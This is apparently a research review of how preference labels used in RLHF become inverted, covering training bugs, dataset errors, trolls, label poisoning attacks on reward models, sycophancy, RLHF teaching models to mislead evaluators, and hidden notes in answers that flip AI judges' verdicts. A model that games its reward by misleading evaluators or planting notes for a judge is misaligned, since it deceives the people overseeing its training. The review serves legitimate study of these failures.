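the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. While reorganizing the code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. On its own, this mistake would normally have led to gibberish, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* explains, but the bug reversed the penalty as well. The likely reason is that the code counted the penalty as part of the reward. Flipping the whole expression would then reward drift, and flipping the penalty a second time would turn it back into a penalty. That leaves

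$$-r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

and the best policy under this objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}$. The model therefore wrote fluent text with the lowest reward it could find. The instructions had told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop a run, like the cord that Toyota's assembly-line workers can pull.

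Swapping every winner and loser in a dataset also negates the reward, so the accident is a reasonable example of what complete inversion does. Labels can be completely inverted even when the model's output is fluent.

### The wrong top scores in UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback is a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. Argilla, a data-annotation company, sorted the answers by score and noticed that some with the highest possible score, 10, had very negative written critiques. It quickly found hundreds of these cases and later identified about 2,000 affected examples.

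The score matters because developers turned it into preference labels. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that the binarized version labels the highest-scoring answer "chosen" and one of the other three, picked at random, "rejected." Developers used this version to train the chatbot Zephyr-7B-beta. An answer with a false 10 will almost always become the chosen one, unless another answer also scored 10. If the chosen answer was really the worst of the four, the label is inverted whichever answer is rejected. If it was really the second best, the label is inverted only when the best answer is rejected, which happens a third of the time.

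If each of the 2,000 examples belongs to a different prompt, the error affected about 3% of pairs. Argilla's new version of the dataset changed the chosen answer in about 50% of cases, mostly because it used the average of GPT-4's separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following instead of the overall score. Neither method is clearly the correct one. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that when these qualities conflict, a single label in the binarized data has to put one of them first.

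Argilla used the new labels to train a model called Notus with Zephyr's training method. On AlpacaEval, a test of chatbot answers, Notus won 91.4% of its comparisons and Zephyr won 90.6%. On MT-Bench, another test, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr scored 7.34. The new scoring method bypassed the false scores but also changed many other labels, so these results don't measure how much damage the false scores alone did.

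### Hostile users mostly leave honest feedback

The best evidence on trolls comes from Meta's public chatbot BlenderBot 3. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers judge a sample of the messages people sent it. The crowdworkers rated 31% of the messages poor, and 42% of those (about 13% of the sample) rude or inappropriate. But a rude user may still label responses correctly, so these figures don't measure how often trolls reverse preference labels.

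Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, compared users' thumbs up or down on a chatbot's replies with crowdworkers' independent ratings. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, which was the case for 26% of conversations. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers rated 81% of liked replies good, compared with 77% of replies with no feedback and about 45% of disliked ones. In the other conversations, the figures were 92%, 85% and about 50%.

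These ratings allow a rough estimate of how accurate preference labels would be if each pair contained a random liked reply and a random disliked one, with the liked reply labeled better. Among pairs where the crowdworkers rated one reply good and the other bad, the label would be right about 92% of the time in standard conversations and 84% in adversarial ones. An earlier, smaller check in *BlenderBot 3* (2022) implies about 90% overall, based on crowdworkers agreeing with 70% of likes and 79% of dislikes.

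So hostile conversations produced worse feedback, but it wasn't inverted on average. That average could still hide a few users who deliberately clicked the wrong button. Statistical models that estimate each person's accuracy could find these users if the platform records who left each reaction and each person leaves enough reactions.

### Why cheating for money rarely inverts labels

Paid annotators who cheat usually want to earn more per hour, so they have little reason to consistently choose the wrong label. For OpenAI's 2019 project, the labeling company Scale AI mixed in questions that several trusted workers had already answered, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. An annotator who consistently inverts labels does worse on such questions than one who clicks at random, and so is easier to catch.

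Labelers could fool the filter with simple strategies when ratings clustered around 7 and 8. When the company sent labels straight into training, some of a bad worker's labels had already shaped the reward model before the company caught the worker. A shortcut such as always choosing the longer answer is harder to detect, because it may be right on most pairs and wrong only where the longer answer is worse. If enough workers used it, those pairs would form an inverted slice of the dataset.

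Public leaderboards rank models by visitors' votes between pairs of answers, which gives people a different motive for mislabeling. Someone who wants a particular model to rise can vote for it whenever they recognize its answers. These votes are correct when the favored model gave the better answer and inverted when it gave the worse one. If the model deserves to win half its comparisons, the manipulator is right half the time and looks like someone guessing.

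Dishonest votes can move a ranking more easily than a reward model. On the Elo scale that many leaderboards use, a 10-point lead corresponds to winning 51.4% of contests. A model with 5,000 votes and a 50% win rate would need about 150 dishonest votes to reach 51.4%. Honest voters would have chosen the model about half the time anyway, so only about 75 of those votes would be wrong labels, a tiny part of any dataset built from the whole leaderboard.

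### What happens when researchers reverse labels on purpose

Ju and colleagues also simulated trolls. They trained a classifier to separate safe from unsafe messages, using only 200 labeled examples from simulated users. With honest users, its error rate on test messages was 4%. When half the users were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, about 40% of all labels were wrong, and the error rate rose to 31%. When the same trolls gave random labels instead of reversed ones, about 20% of labels were wrong, and the error rate was 16%.

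The hardest trolls to handle were those who submitted only subtle unsafe messages and labeled them all safe. The error rate was 21% without filtering, but the five methods that removed or reversed suspicious labels raised it to between 28% and 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the problem was a lack of correctly labeled examples of this kind. These messages form a small slice of the data with inverted labels, and the filters learned from the same bad labels they were supposed to find.

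Puri and Prakash (2026) found a much larger effect in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* when they retrained finished reward models on inverted labels. They took two strong public models, which had been trained on 26 million preference pairs, and trained each further on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical or financial questions, with the harmful advice labeled as better in every pair. As a control, they instead trained each model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favored the more polite one. The table gives the share of test pairs on which the Llama-based model scored the harmful answer higher.

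| Test pairs | Before | Politeness control | Medical labels inverted | Financial labels inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0% | 22% | 99% | 97% |
| Financial advice | 0% | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Relationship advice | 0% | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| All eight kinds of advice | 0% | 10% | 88% | 98% |
| Open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 17% | 37% |

The reversal spread to kinds of advice that the new labels didn't cover, but much less to open-ended questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A standard test would hardly have revealed the reversal. The overall score on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, fell from 83.8 to about 79, which was still higher than the other public model's score before any retraining. The safety score fell by 7 to 11 points.

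The control helps explain why so few labels had such a large effect. Before retraining, sound advice outscored harmful advice by 37 points on average. Training on politeness alone cut this gap to 3 points, because the model's internal representations of the two kinds of answer became much more alike. A small further change was then enough to reverse the order, which happened only in the models trained on harmful labels.

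Language models were less affected by the same pairs. After DPO, the Llama language model gave the harmful answer a higher likelihood per token on 67% to 71% of pairs, up from 25%. For a Qwen model, the share rose only from 23% to about 30%. The DPO-trained models produced no misaligned answers in 800 attempts at open-ended questions, so a model that gives harmful text a higher likelihood on a test doesn't necessarily write such text.

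Puri and Prakash gave the models only inverted labels in the last stage of training, with no correct ones to outweigh them. If they had mixed the same 1,000 labels into the original dataset of 26 million, the inverted labels would have been 0.004% of the total and would probably have had little effect. The experiment is closer to a case where a coding error reverses a small final batch, or where someone tampers with a public reward model before others download it.

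For attacks on a whole dataset, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove a lower limit on the number of labels that must change. They study a simplified form of DPO in which reversing one label shifts the gradient of the loss by a fixed amount, at most $2\beta$ in size. Let $g$ be the gradient of the original loss at the model the attacker wants. To make training end at that model, the reversed labels have to cancel $g$, so their number must be at least

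$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{2\beta}.$$

An attacker who wants to move the model further has to reverse more labels. Since the loss adds up over all pairs, doubling the dataset with similar pairs roughly doubles $g$, so the attacker needs to reverse a certain share of the labels rather than a fixed number. The limit is only the minimum number of reversals needed, and some targets can't be reached with any number. Yang and colleagues also derive conditions under which no attack with a given number of reversals can succeed.

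The concentration of reversed labels matters as much as their number. Shen and colleagues trained reward models with 30% of labels reversed at random, and the models kept most of their accuracy. But suppose one kind of pair makes up 5% of a dataset, and 80% of its labels are right. Turning 30% of that kind's labels from right to wrong would change only 1.5% of all the labels, but it would make a reward model score the better and worse answers in those pairs equally. Any more would make it score the worse ones higher.

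## Do people reliably prefer confident or flattering answers that are wrong?

In most experiments, people still choose the correct answer more often than the wrong one, though confidence and flattery make them choose it less often. Their accuracy has fallen below one half mainly when they couldn't easily check the facts and saw an argument only for the wrong answer. Votes on one public leaderboard also show signs of inversion on pairs where the user makes a moral claim that doesn't hold up.

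### How careful annotators can get most pairs wrong

An annotator who can't verify an answer has to judge it by signs such as how sure it sounds, how well it reads and whether it fits what they already believe. These signs often help, but on some pairs they favor the wrong answer, and even an honest, attentive annotator will then tend to choose it.

The Bradley-Terry model gives a simple way to separate bias from inversion. Suppose the wrong answer in a pair has the better style. The chance that an annotator picks the correct one is then

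$$p=\sigma(c-s),$$

where $c$ is how strongly the evidence the annotator can see favors the correct answer, and $s$ is how strongly style favors the wrong one. Any $s$ above zero is a bias, but accuracy drops below one half only if $s$ is larger than $c$. If annotators would be right 80% of the time with equal styles, $c$ is 1.39. A style advantage of 1 lowers their accuracy to 60%, and an advantage of 1.8 lowers it to 40%. When a question is so hard that annotators see no evidence either way, $c$ is zero and even a slight style advantage inverts the labels.

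The same bias raises accuracy when the correct answer has the better style. If that is true of half the pairs, annotators with a bias of 1.8 are right 96% of the time on those pairs and about 40% of the time on the rest. Their overall accuracy is 68%, so the average doesn't show that most labels in the second half are inverted.

People are reasonably good at picking the more accurate answer when style offers few clues. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to write two long factual answers to each question, then planted errors in one. Three non-expert annotators chose the answer without planted errors 77% of the time, excluding ties. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people's choices matched an AI judge's ranking by correctness on 41 of 57 pairs (72%).

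### Flattering answers to mistaken users

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran an early test with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Each misconception was stated by a user and paired with two answers, one that corrected it with an explanation and one that agreed with it. To make the wrong answers persuasive, the researchers told a model to deceive people subtly and used a preference model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers then judged each pair without looking anything up.

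The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correct answer, but as the misconceptions got harder, the rate at which they did so fell, though only towards one half, even against wrong answers far more polished than usual. The crowdworkers weren't the users who held the misconceptions, so the test measured persuasion more than flattery. People might do worse when the correct answer contradicts their own view.

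The preference model used to train Claude 2, which learned partly from human labels, scored the sycophantic answer above a bare denial such as "I don't think that's right" 95% of the time. When the alternative was a correction with an explanation, it scored the sycophantic answer higher on 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Judged by truth, the 95% result is a strong inversion, although a bare denial isn't very helpful either.

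Sharma and colleagues also looked for flattery in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 mark each pair on 23 features, then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but annotators also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. In the formula above, a shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to an $s$ of 0.24. A shift of that size could invert only pairs where annotators would otherwise be right less than 56% of the time.

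In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) did a larger analysis at Meta that separated valid claims from invalid ones. An AI grader used a seven-step scale to score how far each answer agreed with the user. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in votes from the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from pairs where the user was right.

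On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The Chatbot Arena gap means that when two answers differed in agreeableness, voters chose the more agreeable one at least 62% of the time, or 74% if ties were as common as in the rest of the Arena data. If the less agreeable answer was always better, voters were right only 26% to 38% of the time, which would make this an inverted slice.

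That last assumption is a strong one, because the scale counts a gentle correction as more agreeable than a firm one, and a reader might sensibly prefer the gentle one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that, across the Arena data as a whole, preferred answers were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to endorse claims they should have challenged. The slice is a good candidate for inverted labels, but confirming this would require someone to judge which answer in each pair was better.

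### Why user ratings don't settle the question

In several recent studies, people talked to chatbots themselves. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that participants rated a sycophantic model's responses about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

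In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) assigned about 400 people to one of four versions of the same model. On a test in which a simulated user kept pushing back, the version instructed to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the unmodified version 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Participants still found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly above the unmodified one.

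These ratings show that people can approve of a chatbot less when it is accurate, but they don't show inversion. Naveed and Fain's participants discussed contested policies or got feedback on their emails, so nobody had to choose between a right and a wrong answer. A developer who turned such ratings into preference labels would introduce a bias against the accurate model, but nobody has measured how many of those labels would be wrong.

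Users are least able to give correct labels when a chatbot has already convinced them of something false. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found signs in 0.048% of them that a user had adopted a distorted belief. In conversations with the potential for such distortion, the most common mechanism was the chatbot validating what the user already thought. Most users who adopted a distorted belief kept expressing it and showed no regret. If they rated the answers that convinced them, they would probably give high ratings, and most labels in this very small part of the dataset would then be inverted.

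### Confident answers hide their errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of models' answers with hidden instructions to sound either uncertain or authoritative. Crowdworkers, who were told to check Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers marked 300 answers themselves for comparison. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 2.2% of assertive answers, while the researchers reported them in 24.6%. For hesitant answers, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%.

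If the researchers were right and their sample was typical, crowdworkers missed at least 91% of the errors in assertive answers, compared with at least 43% in hesitant ones. But missing an error doesn't by itself make an annotator prefer the wrong answer. An annotator who never notices errors can't use them to choose between two answers, and will pick the correct one about half the time if the answers don't differ in other ways.

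A difference in tone between two answers could invert their label. Crowdworkers reported fewer errors in the assertive answers than in the hesitant ones, whereas the researchers reported more. Overall quality ratings also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). An assertive wrong answer might therefore beat a hesitant correct one more often than not, but Hosking and colleagues didn't test pairs of that kind. The researchers' percentages also fit 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 hesitant ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

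### When people see only the wrong side's argument

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's work before and after RLHF. In the reading task, evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question, given a long passage and the model's argument for one of the answers. In the programming task, students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. RLHF changed how often people judged the model's work correctly, even though it hardly changed how often the models were right.

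| Task | Evaluators' accuracy, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Only one of the three overall accuracies ended below one half. With 250 questions, its margin of error is at least six points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the scoring may have contributed. Wen and colleagues treated 50% confidence as rejecting the model's answer, so an evaluator who was unsure about a correct answer was marked wrong.

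The last column is better evidence of inversion. When the trained model argued for the wrong answer in the reading task, evaluators were right only 30% to 35% of the time. On wrong programs, their accuracy dropped to 52%, just above one half. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because evaluators earned more for correct decisions and spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs. One evaluator accepted an argument because of statistics the model had made up.

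The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes an attempt by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll to repeat the training behind these results. They found that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward model was never given the story. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw the score rise while accuracy fell. They tested only the version with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human evaluations.

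The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but the human judgments are still evidence that a persuasive wrong argument can push accuracy below one half. An earlier experiment found the same effect, though the researchers did no RLHF of their own. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether claims were true, when other people had written those claims to be deceptive. Some participants got no help. Others saw Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's explanation, both of these, or ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim. The table gives their accuracy, split by whether ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right conclusion.

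| What participants saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

The 35% accuracy is a real inversion. Each group had only 16 people, but the margin of error is about 12 points, so even the upper end is below 50%. The inversion doesn't show in the average because ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, and its explanations raised overall accuracy from 59% to 74%.

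A preference label usually comes from comparing two answers, which is closer to seeing both sides argued. Accuracy was 56% when people saw both sides, and Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers, who also saw a case for each side, tended to choose correctly. Inverted labels are therefore more likely when the correct answer isn't argued well, perhaps because it is short, hesitant or a bare denial.

### Why adding annotators can make the labels worse

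Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's preferences as one way to reduce sycophancy. This works where each person is right more than half the time. On an inverted slice it does the opposite. If five annotators judge a pair independently and each has a 40% chance of being right, the chance that at least three are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.4^k\,0.6^{5-k}=0.230+0.077+0.010=0.317.$$

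If five annotators are each right 40% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. With 25 annotators it is right about 15% of the time. If the annotators always give the same label because they share a blind spot, the majority is right 40% of the time however many there are.

Majority voting can also make the problem harder to see. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time on 95% of the pairs and 40% of the time on the other 5%. Replacing single labels with five-person majority votes raises overall accuracy from 78% to 91%, but lowers accuracy on that 5% from 40% to 32%. A reward model trained on the single labels would learn to score the wrong answers in that 5% higher than the right ones by 0.41. Trained on the majority labels, it would score them higher by 0.77.

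### What helps people choose correctly

Showing people outside evidence is the best-supported remedy. On claims ChatGPT got wrong, Si and colleagues' participants were right 54% of the time with Wikipedia passages and 35% with ChatGPT's explanation. With both, they were right 43% of the time, but the improvement over the explanation alone could be due to chance, so evidence may not undo a persuasive argument that people also read. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested 308 people and found that they relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanations contradicted themselves. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

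Extra time helps only if annotators use it. Si and colleagues set no time limit, but participants spent about one minute per claim when given ChatGPT's explanation and two and a half minutes when given the passages. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to look facts up, but they still missed most errors. Neither Hosking's team nor Wen's compared different time limits, so the effect of time alone is unclear.

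The evidence on expertise is weak too. Hosking and colleagues' markings differed greatly from the crowdworkers', but those markings also served as the correct answers, so they can't show how accurate experts are. The students in Wen and colleagues' study knew Python and could run the code, yet they accepted almost half of the wrong programs from the model trained with RLHF.

Asking people to rate correctness separately helps in part. Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different request, which should have lost points for relevance but not for factual accuracy. Crowdworkers marked them down on both, so a bad overall impression lowers the separate ratings too. But people who checked for specific errors first gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely.

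People are much better at recognizing flattery when asked about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would exceed a random rating of a less sycophantic one about 95% of the time. Asking annotators a separate question about flattery could therefore identify pairs whose preference labels need checking, even if the annotators enjoy the flattering answer.

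AI assistance has had mixed results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) notes that people working with CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out errors, did no better than the model alone. It also notes that debates between AI systems help only when the judge knows less than the debaters. AI judges can also favor confident or flattering answers, as people can.

Developers don't have to rely on human impressions when someone can verify a task's answers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for correctness instead of apparent quality, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

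## What happens when labelers let an AI system choose?

Labels usually become more accurate, because current AI judges tend to pick the better answer more often than a hurried worker does. But a judge can be wrong on most pairs of a particular kind, and annotators who copy it will invert the same labels. Their agreement makes those labels look more reliable than they are. Researchers have measured how often crowdworkers use AI in surveys and writing tasks, but no published study seems to have done so for preference labeling.

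### How often paid workers use AI

The first estimate came from a writing task. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on other summaries of the same abstracts, some written by people before ChatGPT existed and some by ChatGPT. On abstracts it hadn't seen in training, the classifier was right 97% of the time. It marked between 33% and 46% of the workers' 46 summaries as AI-written, depending on how strict the threshold was. Keystroke logs supported the result, since at the stricter threshold the classifier marked as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

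The researchers chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the figure doesn't apply to other tasks. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), found that AI wrote about a third of the summaries submitted on Prolific, a platform popular with academics.

Later studies found that the rate depends heavily on the platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in mid-2025. They flagged 8% of the 50 Prolific participants and 84% of the 49 Mechanical Turk participants as likely AI users. They couldn't confirm who had used AI, and 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related IP addresses, so some may have been working together.

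The largest study observed AI use directly. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, to the times of their submissions. ChatGPT contributed to 1.0% of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, with no upward trend. About 68% of the workers used it for at least one submission, but 5% of them made 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher, because three quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers didn't have.

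About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other answers in a fixed format, so workers use AI on tasks that resemble preference labeling. But Sehgal and colleagues grouped labeling with opinions and attitudes, and gave no separate rate for it.

The only evidence on preference labeling itself comes from workers' reports and leaked documents. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) describes contractors who rate and critique sets of ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI. He then reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) that multiple contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happens "all the time." According to internal documents described by Futurism, contractors on a Scale AI project for Google in 2023 and 2024 submitted "GPT-generated thought processes."

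None of this shows how often AI made the choice between answers, since a contractor might use a chatbot only to write the critique. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of suspected AI users got a multiple-choice comprehension question right, compared with 91% of everyone else, although all three chatbots the researchers tried answered it correctly. Some of the suspected AI users may have used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

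Cox also found an annotator who inverted labels without using AI. This contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, described sabotaging training by either choosing at random or deliberately choosing the worst output. If the contractor could identify the better answer 85% of the time and used the two methods equally often, about a third of the labels would be right.

### When copying a judge inverts labels

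Suppose an annotator is right with probability $h$ when working alone, an AI judge is right with probability $j$ on a certain kind of pair, and the annotator copies the judge on a fraction $w$ of those pairs. The annotator's accuracy on them is then

$$p=(1-w)h+wj.$$

Copying the judge raises accuracy wherever the judge's accuracy, $j$, is greater than the labelers' own accuracy, $h$. It can push accuracy below one half only where $j$ is below one half.

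Suppose a hurried worker is right 65% of the time on all kinds of pairs, and an AI judge is right 95% of the time on most pairs but only 30% of the time on a slice that makes up 5% of the data. If the worker always copies the judge, overall accuracy rises from 65% to 92%, but accuracy on the slice falls from 65% to 30%. The slice becomes inverted, with accuracy below 50%, once the worker copies the judge on more than 43% of its pairs.

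The same formula applies to a whole crowd of labelers, with $w$ as the share of labels that come from the judge. Accuracy on the slice would hardly change at the 1% rate observed on Prolific, but it would fall to 36% at the 84% rate that Xu and Malkin suspected on Mechanical Turk.

### Tests on which AI judges did worse than chance

Researchers have built several sets of answer pairs to find where AI judges fail. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the wrong answer tends to look better. To make some of these pairs, the researchers had a weak model answer the instruction, then paired its answer with a stronger source's answer to a similar but different instruction.

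Judges based on ChatGPT, LLaMA-2 and Falcon scored around or below the 50% that guessing would give on the adversarial pairs. ChatGPT's result is partly circular, because the researchers had dropped candidate pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right, but they hadn't selected pairs to fool the other two. A reward model trained on AI labels was right on only 31% of the pairs, and one trained on human labels on 38%, so both were inverted there. GPT-4 scored between 73% and 83%, depending on the prompt. Two experts agreed on 57 of 60 pairs, so the pairs were not ambiguous.

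*JudgeBench* (2024) tests whether a judge can recognize correct answers to hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, reports that GPT-4o often did only slightly better than guessing and that reward models scored between 59% and 64%. *RM-Bench* (2024) varies the style of right and wrong answers separately. A leading reward model averaged 70%, but scored 47% on the hard pairs, where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

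### Current judges have fixed most of these failures

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) gives recent scores for AI judges on JudgeBench, LLMBar and RewardBench 2. The judge picks the better of two answers in JudgeBench and LLMBar, so guessing would score 50%, and the best of four in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%.

| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar, all pairs | RewardBench 2 |
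|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | 74.2% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 84.4% | 87.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1% | 89.6% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |

The LLMBar column combines 100 ordinary pairs with 319 adversarial ones, but we can still calculate a minimum accuracy on the adversarial pairs. Opus 5.5 got about 36 of the 419 pairs wrong. Even if all of those were adversarial, it would have judged about 89% of the adversarial pairs correctly. The same calculation gives at least 66% for Haiku 5.5, the weakest judge in the table, so none of the four judges is inverted on the adversarial set as a whole.

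The hard pairs in RM-Bench have become easier too. Subramanian ran the full benchmark on four decision models, which return a choice with a probability and write no text. They scored between 73% and 82% on the hard pairs.

Small models remain weak judges. *VERA* (2026) reports that, even after training meant to improve them, a judge with 8 billion parameters scored 57% on JudgeBench and 65% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, and one with 14 billion scored 62% and 70%. Reasoning makes up for much of the difference in size. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 66% on JudgeBench without reasoning and 84% with it.

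These scores may overstate how well a worker's chatbot would do. Subramanian told every judge not to reward length, formatting or a confident tone, and averaged the results over both orders of the answers. A worker who pastes two answers into a chatbot probably does neither. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, adding a few rules of this kind raised GPT-4's accuracy on adversarial pairs from 73% to 81%.

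New tests also keep revealing new weaknesses in AI judges. *BiasScope* (2026) inserted features that trigger known biases into JudgeBench pairs. GPT-4o was wrong on 75% of the altered pairs, a strong inversion, while the most robust of the five models tested was wrong on 20%. GPT-4o is an old model, but the result is a reminder that a judge can do well on a standard test and badly on a modified version of it.

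Text addressed to the judge can also create an inverted slice. Subramanian ended each wrong answer with a note to the evaluator. The notes reversed at most 2.3% of correct verdicts by the four judges in the table, but 49% of those by Mercury-Decide, a decision model, and 77% of those by Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning. On pairs with such a note, Mercury-Decide would be right about 43% of the time and the Qwen model about 15%. A language model in training could learn to write such notes if they raised its reward.

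### How five votes can carry the weight of three

Suppose five workers label a pair, but three of them copy the same model's choice, so the five votes represent only three separate opinions. The model and the two independent workers are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated.

If all five votes agree, someone who takes them for independent will calculate that the label is right with probability

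$$\frac{0.7^5}{0.7^5+0.3^5}=0.986.$$

The correct calculation has three opinions in it and gives 0.927, so the chance of error is about five times higher than it seems.

A simple majority vote does worse still. The three copied votes always outnumber the other two, so the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as the model alone. Counting the model's choice once raises that to 78%, and five independent workers would reach 84%. On a slice where the model is right only 30% of the time, the five-vote majority is also right 30% of the time, while counting the model's choice once would raise that to 62%.

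Meanwhile, agreement between workers rises. Two independent workers who are each 70% accurate agree on 58% of pairs. When three of the five votes are copies of the same AI system's choice, average agreement is 71%. Someone who assumed independent errors would infer from that figure that the workers are 82% accurate.

How often this happens depends on how common copying is. If each worker independently has a 1% chance of copying, at least three of the five votes are copied on about one pair in 100,000. That rises to 16% of pairs if the chance is 30%, and to 97% of pairs if it is 84%.

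Workers who use different models still share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined nine AI judges on a task that included spotting contradictions. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, about 50 in all, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. A standard formula converts the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent votes:

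$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

With $n=9$ and $\bar\rho=0.39$, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. In the five-vote example above, three of the ten pairs of votes are identical and the rest are unrelated, so $\bar\rho=0.3$ and a plain count of all five is equivalent to 2.3 independent votes. Counting the identical votes as one would give the full weight of three independent votes, but this requires knowing which votes are copies.

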